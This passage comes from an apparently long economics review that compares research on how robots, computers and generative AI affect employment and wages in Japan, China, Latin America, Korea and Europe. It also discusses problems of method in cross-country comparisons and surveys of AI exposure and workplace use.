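Employment in robot-using zones grew largely because their population did. The employment-to-population ratio, which Acemoglu and Restrepo use, shows no clear change in Japan, much as in Germany. People who moved to a robot-using zone, or stayed in one instead of leaving, would otherwise have lived elsewhere in Japan, so the 1.9% probably overstates the gain for the country as a whole. Total hours also stayed about the same, because people worked shorter hours on average. The rise in hourly pay is the clearest benefit and the sharpest contrast with the United States.

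The authors' explanation has also changed. In a 2021 column on the website of RIETI, a Japanese research institute, they credited the result partly to exports of cars and electrical machinery. In the 2022 version they found no sign that cheaper robots raised exports, and the extra output went to customers in Japan. They now think domestic demand could bring similar gains in other countries. They also say that long-term contracts, pay that rises with seniority, and unions organised by company may have made Japanese workers less likely to resist robots.

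Part of the difference between the Japanese and American results comes from the method. Adachi, Kainuma and colleagues (2019) had already applied the American regional approach to Japan, using international robot counts. They found no clear relationship between robots and total employment, and a positive one in manufacturing. Neither this approach nor the one based on robot prices shows the job losses found in America, but only the price-based approach shows a clear gain in total employment.

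The task model gives a possible reason why the two might differ. When robots that already do the welding get cheaper, firms save money and nobody is displaced. People are displaced when robots become able to do tasks that people used to do. A fall in price usually comes with both changes, and Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito say they cannot separate them. Even so, a study based on robot prices may pick up more of the savings than one based on the spread of robots into new tasks.

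### Middle-income countries

China's experience looks more like America's. Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2022), in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, followed Chinese households through repeated surveys. A rise in exposure to robots of one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, lowered employment by 7.5% and hourly earnings by 9%. People who kept their jobs worked about 14% longer, whereas in Japan robots came with shorter hours and higher hourly pay. The losses in China fell mainly on less educated workers, and exposed families borrowed more to keep up their spending.

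This fits the earlier example in which a machine saves less money where wages are low, so that lower prices create too few new jobs. It does not prove that explanation, because China differs from Japan in many other ways. The Chinese figures are also measured per standard deviation of exposure, while the American ones are measured per robot per thousand workers, so we cannot tell from 7.5% in China and 0.39 points in America which country's workers lost more per robot.

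Workers can also lose jobs to robots in another country. Many Mexican factories make goods or parts for American buyers, partly because Mexican labour is cheaper, and American firms that automate this work have less reason to buy from Mexico. Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, found that between 1990 and 2015 employment did worse in Mexican regions that depended on exports to American industries with more robots. Kugler, Kugler and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Robots and Their Impacts in the Tropics*, found a similar pattern in Colombian social security records, with lower employment and earnings in places more exposed to American robots. Women and older workers were among those who lost most.

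A Mexican region with no robots of its own can still be highly exposed, through trade, to robots in other countries. Multiplying the US estimate by the number of robots in Mexico would miss the resulting job losses. Trade also makes the gains in rich countries harder to add up, because exporters there take some of their work from workers abroad, whom national studies leave out.

### A different technology in Korea

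Korea uses more robots per worker than any other country in the data of Dauth and colleagues, but the most recent Korean evidence is more about software than machines. In *The Labor Market Impact of Digital Technologies*, Aum and Shin (2025) compared Korean regions with more and less exposure to AI, big data and the "internet of things" (equipment that sends data over a network).

High-skilled workers and women lost the most employment, especially in services outside the IT industry. Computers and robots had earlier harmed mainly low-skilled men in manufacturing, in the same country and under the same labour laws. A study of robots may therefore show a lot about how a country's institutions work but be a poor guide to which workers generative AI will affect.

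In the IT services industry, employment of high-skilled workers fell while advertised vacancies for them rose. Aum and Shin interpret this as a move towards newer skills, with firms looking for different people from those they had employed. Anyone looking only at vacancies would have concluded that demand for skilled workers was growing.

### Why firms and regions give different answers

Studies of individual firms usually make automation look better for jobs than regional studies do. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, examined 55,390 French manufacturing firms. Only 598 of them adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, but these were large firms that employed about a fifth of manufacturing workers. The adopters hired more people, but their competitors shrank, and total employment fell in industries where adoption was higher.

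The same country and the same data thus give a positive answer for adopting firms and a negative one for industries. An invented industry shows how this happens:

| Workers | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms that buy robots | 100 | 110 | +10% |
| Their competitors | 300 | 280 | −7% |
| Whole industry | 400 | 390 | −2.5% |

Firms that buy robots cut their prices and take customers from firms that don't. Comparing the two groups shows a gap of about 17 percentage points in favour of robots, even though the industry has lost 10 jobs. Firms without robots are a bad comparison group because they lost customers to the firms with robots.

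If firms that automate add 10 jobs and their competitors lose 20, the effect on a region depends on where the competitors are. If all the firms are in one region, that region loses 10 jobs, and perhaps more once people spend less in local shops. If the competitors are in another region, the first region gains 10 jobs and the second loses 20. If the competitors are abroad, the whole country gains jobs. A regional study can also include new jobs at contractors that supply the growing firms, as happened in Germany. A study of only the firms themselves would leave those jobs out.

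Firms that buy robots also differ from other firms before they buy them. In *Robots and Firms*, Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021) studied Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 and found that better-performing firms were more likely to adopt robots. Adopters increased their output by 20% to 25% and their employment by about 10% within four years, while firms without robots lost a substantial number of jobs. They adjusted for earlier differences between the firms, but a good manager may both buy robots and win new orders, so the data cannot fully separate the effect of robots from the effect of good management.

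Existing workers may do badly even at a growing firm. *Automatic Reaction* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2019) followed workers at Dutch firms that invested in automation of all kinds, including software. Dauth and colleagues note that these workers, particularly older ones, became more likely to leave, whereas the German factory workers in their own study became more likely to stay. National institutions may explain the difference, but the two studies also covered different technologies and compared workers differently.

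So a positive result for French or Spanish firms does not contradict a negative one for American regions, and it doesn't show that Europe handles robots better. In Germany, for example, Benmelech and Zator found that firms that bought robots grew, while the regional study found no effect on total employment, and both can be right.

The comparison between the United States and Germany is the most reliable, because both studies use regions, the same source of robot data and similar instruments. But the German study covers a period ending seven years later, and the American effect on employment was smaller by 2014. The American and Japanese studies use different instruments as well as covering different countries.

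| Country and study | Unit | Period | Instrument or source of variation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo | Commuting zones | 1990–2007 | Robot adoption in five European countries | Employment ratio −0.39 points and wages −0.77% per extra robot per thousand workers; −0.25 points and −1.13% to 2014 |
| Germany, Dauth and colleagues | Counties | 1994–2014 | Robot adoption in seven other European countries | No change in total employment; about 1.7 manufacturing jobs lost per robot, offset in services |
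| Japan, Adachi and colleagues | Industries | 1978–2017 | Robot prices | Employment +0.44% for each 1% fall in price |
| Japan, Adachi and colleagues | Commuting zones | 1978–2017 | Robot prices | Employment +1.9% per extra robot per thousand workers; no clear change in the employment ratio |
| China, Giuntella and colleagues | People, by local exposure | 2010s | Robot adoption by the same industries abroad | Employment −7.5% and hourly earnings −9% per standard deviation of exposure |
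| Mexico, Faber | Local labour markets | 1990–2015 | Robots in the United States | Fewer jobs where exports to the United States were more exposed |
| Colombia, Kugler and colleagues | Local labour markets | 2010s | Robots in the United States | Lower employment and earnings in exposed places |
| France, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo | Firms and industries | 2010–2015 | None; adopters compared with other firms | Adopters grew, competitors shrank, industry employment fell |
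| Spain, Koch and colleagues | Firms | 1990–2016 | None; adopters compared with similar firms | Adopters' employment +10%; job losses at other firms |

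## Comparisons that pool many countries

National studies of robots use different periods, units and instruments, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between two countries' results comes from the countries themselves. Economists can partly solve this problem by applying one method to many countries. They may then report an average effect, or test whether the effect depends on a national feature such as labour costs. The average can draw on thousands of industries, regions or workers, but the test has only as many cases as there are countries, usually between 10 and 40.

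### Computers and middle-paid jobs

Michaels, Natraj and Van Reenen (2010), in *Has ICT Polarized Skill Demand?*, studied computers and communication equipment (ICT) in the United States, Japan and nine western European countries from 1980 to 2004. They measured demand for a group of workers by the share of an industry's total wages that went to that group. The share going to graduates, for example, rises when an industry hires more graduates or pays them more, so the measure works whether a country's pay or employment adjusts.

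They compared the growth of ICT with the change in each education group's share of the wage bill across 208 combinations of country and industry. Where ICT capital rose by one extra percentage point of an industry's output, the share going to college graduates grew by about 0.5 points more, and the share going to people with a middling education, such as high-school graduates, grew by about 0.8 points less. The share of the least educated hardly differed. These are relative effects. The middle group's share still grew by almost 9 points over the whole period, because many more people reached that level of education.

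ICT was associated with a smaller share for the middle group in all 11 countries, and with a larger share for graduates in every country except Japan. Michaels and colleagues also found some evidence that pay adjusted more in the United States and hours worked more in continental Europe, as Krugman's account predicts. Institutions may therefore have affected how labour markets adjusted, but not the direction of the change.

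ICT alone accounted for only about 9% to 13% of the growth in graduates' share. The same industries, such as finance and telecoms, shifted towards graduates in every country. When the economists allowed each industry its own trend, none of their estimates remained significant, so they could not separate the effect of ICT from anything else those industries had in common.

Other researchers looked at jobs instead of education. In the United States, employment has shifted from middle-paid jobs towards high-paid and low-paid ones, a pattern called job polarisation. Goos, Manning and Salomons (2011), in *Explaining Job Polarization*, looked for the same pattern in 16 European countries between 1993 and 2006. They divided 21 occupations into the eight best paid, the nine in the middle and the four worst paid. Employment in the best-paid group grew relative to the middle group in every country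 except Portugal, and employment in the worst-paid group did so in all 16.

They attribute most of this polarisation to routine tasks, which a programmer can write out as a series of steps. Employment in an occupation one standard deviation more routine than average grew about 1.5% a year more slowly. Moving work abroad mattered less, and changes in wage-setting institutions explained little. Relative pay in Europe showed no strong link with technology, which they thought might reflect minimum wages and collective bargaining. In the 2014 version of their study, which extends the data to 2010, they again describe polarisation as pervasive.

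Fernández-Macías and Hurley dispute this in *Routine-biased technical change and job polarization in Europe*. In their data for 1995–2007, polarisation appears only in some European countries, and in most the better-paid occupations expanded relative to the rest. Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as polarisation, as an invented country shows:

| Occupations | Share of jobs before | Share after | Change (points) |
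| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best paid | 30% | 37% | +7 |
| Middle | 50% | 44% | −6 |
| Worst paid | 20% | 19% | −1 |

Goos and colleagues would count this country as polarising because the worst-paid group lost less than the middle. A researcher who requires growth at both ends would call it upgrading, since only the best-paid jobs gained.

The two sides also disagree about where routine work is found. Goos and colleagues place much of it in the middle of the pay scale, among office clerks and machine operators, so computers that take over routine tasks shrink the middle. Fernández-Macías and Hurley measured tasks differently and did not find routine work concentrated there. They argue that technology moves employment up the whole pay scale, and that the growth of low-paid jobs in some countries needs another explanation. If they are right, European countries need not all follow the American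 pattern, even though computers reached all of them.

### Robots across industries and regions

Robots have a smaller average effect on employment than the American estimate suggests. In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They found that robots strongly raised productivity but did not change employment, apart from a small effect on low-skilled workers, according to Kapetaniou and Pissarides in *Productive Robots and Industrial Employment*.

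An average effect of zero across countries can hide gains in some and losses in others. *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (Bachmann, Gonschor and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 37-country study by de Vries and colleagues linked robots to a falling share of routine manual jobs in rich countries but not in emerging ones. Carbonero, Ernst and Weber (2018), whom Kapetaniou and Pissarides cite, found almost the reverse, with hours worked falling slightly in developed countries and more in emerging ones.

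Both results could be true, because they concern different outcomes. Suppose an emerging country has 100 workers, 40 of them in routine manual jobs, and robots eliminate 10% of jobs of every kind. Routine manual jobs fall to 36 out of 90, which is still 40%. A study of job shares would find no effect, and a study of hours would find a large one.

In *Robots and reshoring*, Chen and Frey (2024) studied local labour markets in eight European countries and produced a separate estimate for each. They used Acemoglu and Restrepo's measure of exposure to robots, with an instrument built from robot adoption elsewhere in Europe. The figures below show the change in the employment-to-population ratio for one more predicted robot per thousand workers, with the approximate 95% margin of error given as a range.

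| Country | Manufacturing jobs | All jobs (points) | Range for all jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | Clear loss | −0.52 | −0.8 to −0.3 |
| Norway | Probable loss | −2.05 | −3.3 to −0.8 |
| United Kingdom | Clear loss | −0.47 | −0.8 to −0.1 |
| Germany | No clear change | −0.09 | −0.2 to 0.0 |
| Sweden | No clear change | −0.30 | −0.7 to +0.1 |
| Denmark | No clear change | +0.49 | −0.9 to +1.9 |
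| Finland | No clear change | +0.28 | −0.9 to +1.5 |
| Spain | Clear loss | +0.15 | −0.1 to +0.4 |

Of the five countries without a significant effect on total employment, Germany and Spain have estimates precise enough to rule out a loss as large as the American one, about 0.4 points. The estimates for Sweden, Denmark and Finland are too imprecise to rule out a loss of that size. Finland has only 70 regions in this comparison, so even a serious loss could go undetected.

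The Norwegian figure is also less alarming than it looks, because countries with few robots came nowhere near adding one per thousand workers. In *Automation and Adjustment in Europe*, an earlier version covering nine countries, Chen and Frey (2021) put the loss per extra robot per thousand workers at 3.22 points in Norway and 0.94 in the United Kingdom, against 0.42 in Italy. They suggest that the first robots a country installs have larger effects than later ones. But the United Kingdom went from only 0.34 robots per thousand workers in 1995 to 0.6 in 2007, so the implied loss was about 0.26 × 0.94, or a quarter of a point.

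Chen and Frey found some support for two explanations of the differences between countries. Some countries invested more in other technologies that create jobs alongside robots, and in some, robots helped bring production back from abroad. The second explanation fits the losses in Mexico, because when production returns to a rich country, another country loses that work.

Estimates for a single country can also conflict. *Robots and Employment: Evidence from Italy* (Dottori, 2020), a Bank of Italy paper, used a similar instrument and data up to 2016 and found no harmful effect on total employment in Italian local labour markets. The Italian estimates in the nine-country comparison cover 1991 to 2011, according to slides from the research project TECHNEQUALITY, while most of the others end in 2007. If a change of years and data can turn a loss into no effect within Italy, a similar gap between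 Italy and Germany may not come from differences in their institutions. Ciarli, Jaccoud and Petit (2022), who studied 144 regions in seven European countries, suggest that the effects depend partly on the occupations, investment and technology of particular regions and industries.

### Labour costs, dismissal rules and unions

To test whether a national feature changes the effect of robots, economists add an interaction term to the regression. In simplified form, Bachmann and colleagues estimated:

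effect of one more robot per thousand workers = a + b × labour costs + c × (labour costs)²

If b and c are both zero, robots have the same effect everywhere. If b is positive, the effect increases with labour costs. With the squared term, the effect can be larger or smaller in countries with mid-level labour costs than in those with low or high costs.

The study uses labour force surveys from 16 European countries between 2000 and 2017, with 11.8 million observations of people who had a job a year earlier and 1.3 million of people who had been unemployed. It estimates how robots changed the chance that someone with a job would be unemployed a year later, and the chance that an unemployed person would find work in that time. The instrument for each country's robot use is robot use in other western European countries. Labour costs are from 2004, so robots installed later could not have affected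 them.

| Labour costs in 2004 | Chance of losing a job | Chance of finding a job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest (Poland, Slovakia) | Fall of less than 0.04 points | About no change |
| Average (Slovenia) | −0.07 points | +0.42 points |
| High (Germany) | −0.04 points | About −0.1 points |

These effects are small, since about 4% of workers in the sample moved from a job to unemployment each year, but they can add up over time. Bachmann and colleagues estimated that by 2017 the 16 countries had about a million more jobs than they would have had if robot use had stayed at its 2004 level. The gain was 2.5% of the working-age population in Slovakia and 1.7% in the Czech Republic, but only 0.14% in Germany and nothing in Poland. In every country, the change in job losses mattered more than the change in hiring.

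Robots' effects on jobs were best in countries with mid-range labour costs, which fits neither of two predictions. The task model gave a reason to expect larger gains in high-wage countries, where a robot saves more money. Bachmann and colleagues expected the opposite, because firms have less reason to replace workers where labour is cheap. They think a shortage of skilled workers limited the gains in the countries with the lowest labour costs.

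The way robots arrived probably matters too. In central and eastern Europe they often came with new factories that foreign companies built, whereas in western Europe firms put them into existing plants. Robots in a new plant do not replace anyone already working there. Slovak carmakers had almost no robots in 2004 and more than 280 per thousand workers in 2016, while the industry's share of employment rose from 1.8% to 3.2%. Some of these Slovak jobs might otherwise have gone to a plant in another country, which a study of Slovak workers would not show.

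The results also leave out people who moved between work and inactivity, which means neither having a job nor looking for one. The surveys do not record the last occupation of inactive people, so Bachmann and colleagues could not assign them a level of exposure to robots. Such a study would miss the many Americans who stopped looking for work after losing their jobs to robots, and the young Germans who never entered a factory. Its positive results therefore do not contradict the American losses as directly as they seem to.

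This may also explain an odd result about age. Robots reduced the risk of job loss for young and middle-aged people in most of the 16 countries, but raised it for people over 55 in countries with average labour costs. That is nearly the reverse of the pattern in Germany, where robots hurt newcomers.

Bachmann and colleagues then split the countries by whether their employment protection was above or below average. At average labour costs, robots reduced job losses about twice as much where protection was strict, and raised hiring slightly less. These differences fit the idea that strict rules discourage both dismissals and hiring, but the difference in hiring is well within the margin of error. The paper concludes that strict protection weakens both effects, which doesn't match its estimates for job losses.

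Robots raised the chance of finding a job in countries where collective agreements covered fewer workers, but had no significant effect on it where coverage was high. They also reduced job losses more where coverage was low. These results don't necessarily conflict with the German finding that strong unions helped factory workers keep their jobs, because a union can protect its members in one region while national agreements affect hiring differently.

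### Innovation systems

Kapetaniou and Pissarides tested whether robots do more for employment in countries that are good at developing and adapting technology. In their model, a factory has workers robots can replace, such as assembly-line workers, and workers who complement the robots' output, such as engineers, managers and sales staff. A country with good research institutes and skilled engineers gets more output from the same robots. It then needs more of the complementary workers, and it sells more abroad because its prices are lower.

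They used data on seven manufacturing industries in the United States and 12 European countries from 2006 to 2016. Their innovation index averages six scores from a World Economic Forum survey of business executives, on subjects such as the quality of research institutes and company spending on research. The effect of robots then depends on the index and on openness to trade:

elasticity = β₁ + β₂ × innovation index + β₃ × trade openness

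The elasticity is roughly the percentage change in hours worked when robots per hour of work rise by 1%. It was 0.15 in every country without the interaction terms, but adding them gave 0.24 in Sweden, 0.20 in Germany, 0.19 in the United States and −0.01 in Italy, which is indistinguishable from zero. The innovation index mattered most in electronics, where robots reduced hours in countries scoring below 4.68 out of 7 and raised them in countries scoring above it. In cars and other transport equipment, even the most innovative countries gained little or nothing.

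These results differ from those of the regional studies of Germany and the United States, which found losses in manufacturing. Growing industries may have been adding both robots and hours, so Kapetaniou and Pissarides also used Japanese robot adoption as an instrument. The estimates for manufacturing as a whole changed little, but the instrument was weaker when they separated the industries.

The national rankings also differ from those of Bachmann and colleagues:

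| Country | Kapetaniou and Pissarides: manufacturing hours if robots per hour rise by 10% | Bachmann and colleagues: total employment by 2017, as a share of working-age population | Chen and Frey: local employment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweden | +2.4% | +0.02% | No clear change |
| Germany | +2.0% | +0.14% | No clear change |
| Italy | About zero | +0.25% | Loss |
| Czech Republic | Possible fall | +1.74% | Not studied |

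The Czech Republic is one of the biggest winners in one study and a likely loser in another. The studies measure different outcomes. One counts hours worked in factories, while the other counts people in all kinds of work and multiplies the effect of a robot by the number of robots added. Even so, predicting the effect of robots in Hungary, for example, from the innovation index would give a pessimistic answer, and predicting it from labour costs would give a more optimistic one.

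### AI before ChatGPT

Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to earlier forms of AI in *New Technologies and Jobs in Europe*. They found that occupations more exposed to AI increased their share of employment on average across 16 European countries in the 2010s, especially occupations with many young and skilled workers. The share fell in only a few countries. They found little sign of any effect on relative pay. Differences between countries seemed to depend on how fast technology spread, education, competition between firms and employment protection.

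*AI and employment in Europe*, by Guarascio and Reljic, covers 2012 to 2022 and concludes that only countries with strong innovation systems benefited from AI. Its score for an occupation's exposure to AI averages AI's overlap with 52 human abilities, giving more weight to the abilities the job uses most. The scores come from American data, so European employment could not have influenced them.

Guarascio and Reljic compared job growth across about 2,300 combinations of country and occupation. Employment grew 0.46 percentage points a year faster in occupations one standard deviation more exposed, an estimate just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. Before they adjusted for workers' education, age and similar characteristics, the estimate was 1.36 points, which suggests that exposed occupations grew largely because they employ the kind of people whose jobs were growing anyway.

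They then estimated the effect separately for four groups of countries, which the European Innovation Scoreboard ranks by innovation. The estimates below are for occupations other than routine office work.

| Group | Examples | Extra growth per year (points) | Approximate range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Innovation leaders | Sweden, Netherlands | 0.85 | +0.3 to +1.4 |
| Strong innovators | Germany, France | 1.19 | +0.5 to +1.9 |
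| Moderate innovators | Italy, Spain | 0.14 | −1.2 to +1.4 |
| Emerging innovators | Poland, Romania | 0.65 | −0.1 to +1.4 |

The paper's conclusion rests on the effect being significant in the top two groups and not in the others, but this does not show that the effect differs between groups. The estimate for the emerging innovators is close to that for the leaders, only less precise. Even the largest gap, about one point between the strong and the moderate innovators, has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The data are compatible with AI exposure having the same effect everywhere.

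### Why a few countries cannot separate the causes

All these tests have a further problem, which would remain even if every estimate were exact. National institutions tend to come in bundles. Suppose economists know exactly how many jobs one robot adds or removes in four invented countries:

| Country | Labour costs | Union coverage | Jobs per robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | High | High | −4 |
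| B | High | High | −4 |
| C | Low | Low | +2 |
| D | Low | Low | +2 |

The result is six jobs worse in countries with high labour costs, and the same countries have high union coverage. Labour costs might explain the whole gap, unions might, or each might explain half, and all three explanations fit the table perfectly. Surveying another million workers in each country would not show which is right.

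Only a country that breaks the pattern can separate the two explanations. Country E has high labour costs but low union coverage. If a robot there removes four jobs, labour costs explain the gap. If it adds two, union coverage does, and if it removes one, each explains half. The conclusion then depends on one country, and if its estimate is −1 with a margin of error of four jobs either way, all three answers are still possible. Country E may also have a large car industry, which could be the cause instead of unions or labour costs.

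The countries that Bachmann and colleagues studied look much like this. They divide as follows:

| | High union coverage | Low union coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict employment protection | Greece, Italy, Portugal, Slovenia | Czech Republic, Germany, Slovakia |
| Weaker employment protection | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Spain, Sweden | Hungary, Poland, United Kingdom |

Of the six countries with low union coverage, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia also had the lowest labour costs in the sample. The other two, Germany and the United Kingdom, are therefore in the position of country E. Bachmann and colleagues note that robot use grew fastest in some of the countries with low coverage, so they cannot tell whether their result reflects unions or the number of robots.

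Millions of observations can make such tests look more certain than they are. The survey covers 11.8 million workers, but labour costs take only 16 values, one for each country. The paper's margins of error allow for similarities between people in the same occupation and year, but not between people in the same country, so they are probably too narrow for labour costs, unions and employment protection. Removing one country at a time changed little, except that leaving out Slovakia strengthened the effects in the countries with the lowest labour costs. This shows that no single country produced the general pattern, but the same institutions still tend to occur together in the remaining 15 countries.

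Kapetaniou and Pissarides face the same difficulty with 13 countries. Italy, Spain and the Czech Republic have by far the lowest innovation scores, and they are also the only countries in the sample outside North America and north-western Europe. Anything else that sets those three apart would give a similar result. The economists tried replacing their index with the share of adults with a degree, but this explained the differences much less well, so education alone is an unlikely cause. They did not test wages or employment protection in the same way.

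Adding countries helps only if the new ones combine the features differently, and this also applies to the 39-country study of job postings covered later. Comparisons within one country avoid part of the problem. Dauth and colleagues compared German regions with more and fewer union members. National law was the same in all of these regions, so it could not explain the differences between them. For the same reason, the comparison cannot show what would happen if Germany changed the law.

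## How countries differ in exposure to AI and in its use

Economists can count robots, but for generative AI they rely on exposure scores and surveys of use. These measures make it easy to confuse three differences between countries: which occupations people work in, which tasks people in the same occupation do, and how much people with the same tasks use AI.

### The mix of occupations

Researchers usually compare countries by giving each occupation one exposure score and averaging the scores over each country's workers. Studies outside the United States usually use American scores, as Hernæs and Kostøl did for Norway. Cazzaniga and colleagues (2024) at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and Gmyrek and colleagues (2023) at the International Labour Organization (ILO) both estimated exposure around the world without allowing for differences in what people in the same occupation do. This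 method gives a manager in a poor country the same score as a manager in a rich one, so countries' averages differ only because their mix of occupations differs.

Rich countries appear more exposed to AI because more of their people work in office and professional jobs. Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, calculated that average exposure in the least developed countries is about 0.5 standard deviations below the American average when only occupations are taken into account.

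OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a more detailed estimate for Europe. In *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU*, Richmond (2026) sorted more than 2,600 occupations into four groups. Occupations where AI could help with less than half of the work are classed as facing "less immediate change". For the rest, Richmond estimated whether lower prices would attract enough new customers to make up for the labour saved. Occupations that pass this test may grow. Most of those that fail are likely to reorganise if the work still needs a person for legal, physical or personal reasons, and have "higher automation potential" if it does not.

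| Share of employment | EU | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less immediate change | 47% | 46% |
| Likely to reorganise | 27% | 24% |
| May grow with AI | 12% | 12% |
| Higher automation potential | 14% | 18% |

Almost the same share of employment is in occupations above the exposure threshold in Europe (53%) and the United States (54%). Richmond attributes the gap in automation potential to Europe's larger share of jobs in manufacturing, transport, care and education. But OpenAI also made new estimates for Europe of how far customers would respond to lower prices and where people remain necessary, so some of the gap may come from those ratings. They are a model's estimates, not observations of prices or jobs.

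Within the EU the differences are much larger. About 75% of employment in Luxembourg is above the threshold, against 41% in Romania. The figures differ only because the mix of occupations differs, since Richmond applied the same ratings to every member state. Eurostat's employment data divide workers only into broad groups, so the calculation also assumes that each group has the same make-up everywhere. In Finland, where more detailed data exist, using the real make-up changed each category by at most 0.85 percentage points.

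### The same job title, different tasks

Accountants may spend the day on spreadsheets and reports in one country and on paper forms in another. Lewandowski and colleagues measured such differences with surveys that ask workers what they do. They relied mainly on an OECD survey of adult skills and added a World Bank survey of 12 poorer countries and a survey of Chinese cities.

They started with an American index of AI's progress in 52 human abilities, like the one Guarascio and Reljic used. Memorisation scores 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, for example, and stamina 0.32. They then used American survey answers to work out which responses go with jobs that need each ability. The questions cover things like how often someone writes emails, calculates prices or gives presentations. In simplified form, the score for each worker is:

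exposure = sum over abilities of (AI's score for the ability × the worker's predicted need for it) / number of abilities relevant to the occupation

The method applies weights derived from American workers to each worker's own answers, so two accountants can get different scores. Across American occupations, its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, so it ranks these occupations much as the older method does.

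Accounting for differences in tasks within occupations widened the gap in AI exposure between the United States and the least developed countries from 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations. These differences explained 78% of the variation between countries and the mix of occupations explained 31%, with an interaction term of −9% correcting for the overlap. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that the IMF and ILO studies overestimated exposure in low- and middle-income countries, where managers, professionals and technicians in particular do less of the work that AI can help with.

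Differences in computer use explain more of the variation in exposure between countries than any other factor the study measured. About 75% of American workers use a computer, against 58% in China, and this difference accounts for about 15% of the gap in exposure between the two countries. Education and literacy also explain some of the variation. Exposure rose between the early 2010s and early 2020s in 12 of the 13 rich countries with two rounds of detailed data, mostly because tasks within occupations changed.

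These estimates are rougher for poor countries than for rich ones. The World Bank survey dates from 2012 to 2014 and covers only towns, so the researchers left out skilled farm workers everywhere. Leaving them out probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. For 55 of the 108 countries, the researchers had no survey of tasks, so they predicted exposure from features such as income per head and internet use. Any link between income and exposure in those countries is therefore partly a result of the method.

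A study that uses American task descriptions to compare levels of exposure across countries will make poorer countries look too similar to the United States. Most employment studies instead rank occupations within one country, and that ranking may be right even if the differences in exposure between occupations are wrong. Suppose software developers are the most exposed occupation in both the United States and Vietnam, but Vietnamese developers do fewer exposed tasks. The gap in exposure between the most and least exposed fifths would then be smaller in Vietnam, so a smaller effect on jobs there would not prove that anything had protected its workers.

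The problem should be milder for Norway or Finland, because task differences are largest in low- and middle-income countries. Matching American occupations to European ones still loses some detail. *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) started with scores for 923 American occupations, which became 410 after matching. It also used a measure based on conversations with the chatbot Claude, which covered only 79% of Finnish workers after conversion. In OpenAI's European estimate, only 498 of the 4,210 links between American and European occupations are exact matches, and nearly half are broad matches.

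### How many people use AI at work

Surveys of AI use differ in whom they ask and what they count as use. The European Union's main figures come from a survey that first asked about generative AI in 2025. According to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), it counts people who used such tools in the previous three months, and most countries carried it out between April and June. *AI use at work in Europe* (Yanatma, 2026) reports that use for work was 15.1% in the EU and 35.4% in Norway, the highest in Europe.

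These are shares of everyone aged 16 to 74, including students and pensioners. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers* gives the same Norwegian figure as a share of workers, which understates use at work. In Finland, 37% of employed people used generative AI at work in 2025, up from 20% in 2024, according to official figures cited by Kauhanen and Rouvinen, while Yanatma's 2025 figure for the whole age group is 25.1%. These figures are consistent if about two-thirds of Finns aged 16 to 74 have a job. If the same proportion have jobs elsewhere, a little over half of Norwegian workers used AI for work in 2025, as did between a fifth and a quarter of workers across the EU.

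| Who | What counts as use | When | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American workers, Bick and colleagues | Generative AI on the job | Late 2024 | 26% |
| American workers, Bick and colleagues | Generative AI on the job | Early 2026 | 43% |
| American adults, Hartley and colleagues | Language models at work | Mid-2025 | 46% |
| American adults, Hartley and colleagues | Language models at work | December 2025 | 36% |
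| EU residents aged 16 to 74, Eurostat | Generative AI for work, past three months | 2025 | 15% |
| EU workers, González Vázquez and colleagues | "AI-powered tools" for work, past 12 months | 2024–25 | 30% |
| Workers in 35 European countries, Henseke | AI at work, with ChatGPT as an example | Mostly early 2024 | 12% |

The American surveys disagree. Kauhanen and Rouvinen cite the one by Hartley and colleagues, in which use fell by ten points in about six months. The surveys by Bick and colleagues show strong growth over a longer period that includes those months, so the fall seems more likely to come from differences in samples or questions than from a real drop in use. The 30% figure for Europe is twice Eurostat's 15%, partly because it is limited to workers and covers a full year and a wider range of tools.

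The figures suggest that American workers use generative AI more than the average EU worker, and that Norwegians use it at least as much as Americans. The size of the gap between the EU and the United States is less certain, because the latest American figure is from early 2026 and the latest for the whole EU is from spring 2025, and use can change a lot in that time. In Latvia, the share of internet users who used AI for work rose from 15.5% in 2025 to 24.8% in 2026, according to the statistics office's annual results, *Mākslīgo intelektu izmanto jau vairāk nekā puse interneta lietotāju Latvijā* (Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, 2026). Among internet users with a job, it was 33.2% in 2026.

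Generative AI use has also grown in Finland and Norway. In Finland, 58% of people aged 16 to 89 used it in 2026, up from 41% a year earlier, according to Statistics Finland's *Tekoälyn käyttö yleistynyt nopeasti* (2026). Most of the growth was in leisure use, and fewer than a third used it for work. In Norway, the share rose from 54% to 69% among people aged 16 to 79, again for all purposes, according to Digi.no's *KI brukes i nesten alle hjem og i fem av ti bedrifter*.

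Figures for Asia are harder to compare, because Eurostat's survey covers only Europe. ITIF (2026), an American think tank, reports from an OECD database that 36.8% of people in OECD countries used generative AI in 2025. That average includes private use and does not give separate rates for Japan and South Korea, which are both members. Liu and Wang (2026), cited in the workplace study by Henseke below, compared countries in 2024 using web traffic and Google searches. Their method can cover countries without surveys, but it cannot separate use for work from use for homework. China's lower computer use suggests that people there use AI less at work than people in the United States do, but this evidence is indirect.

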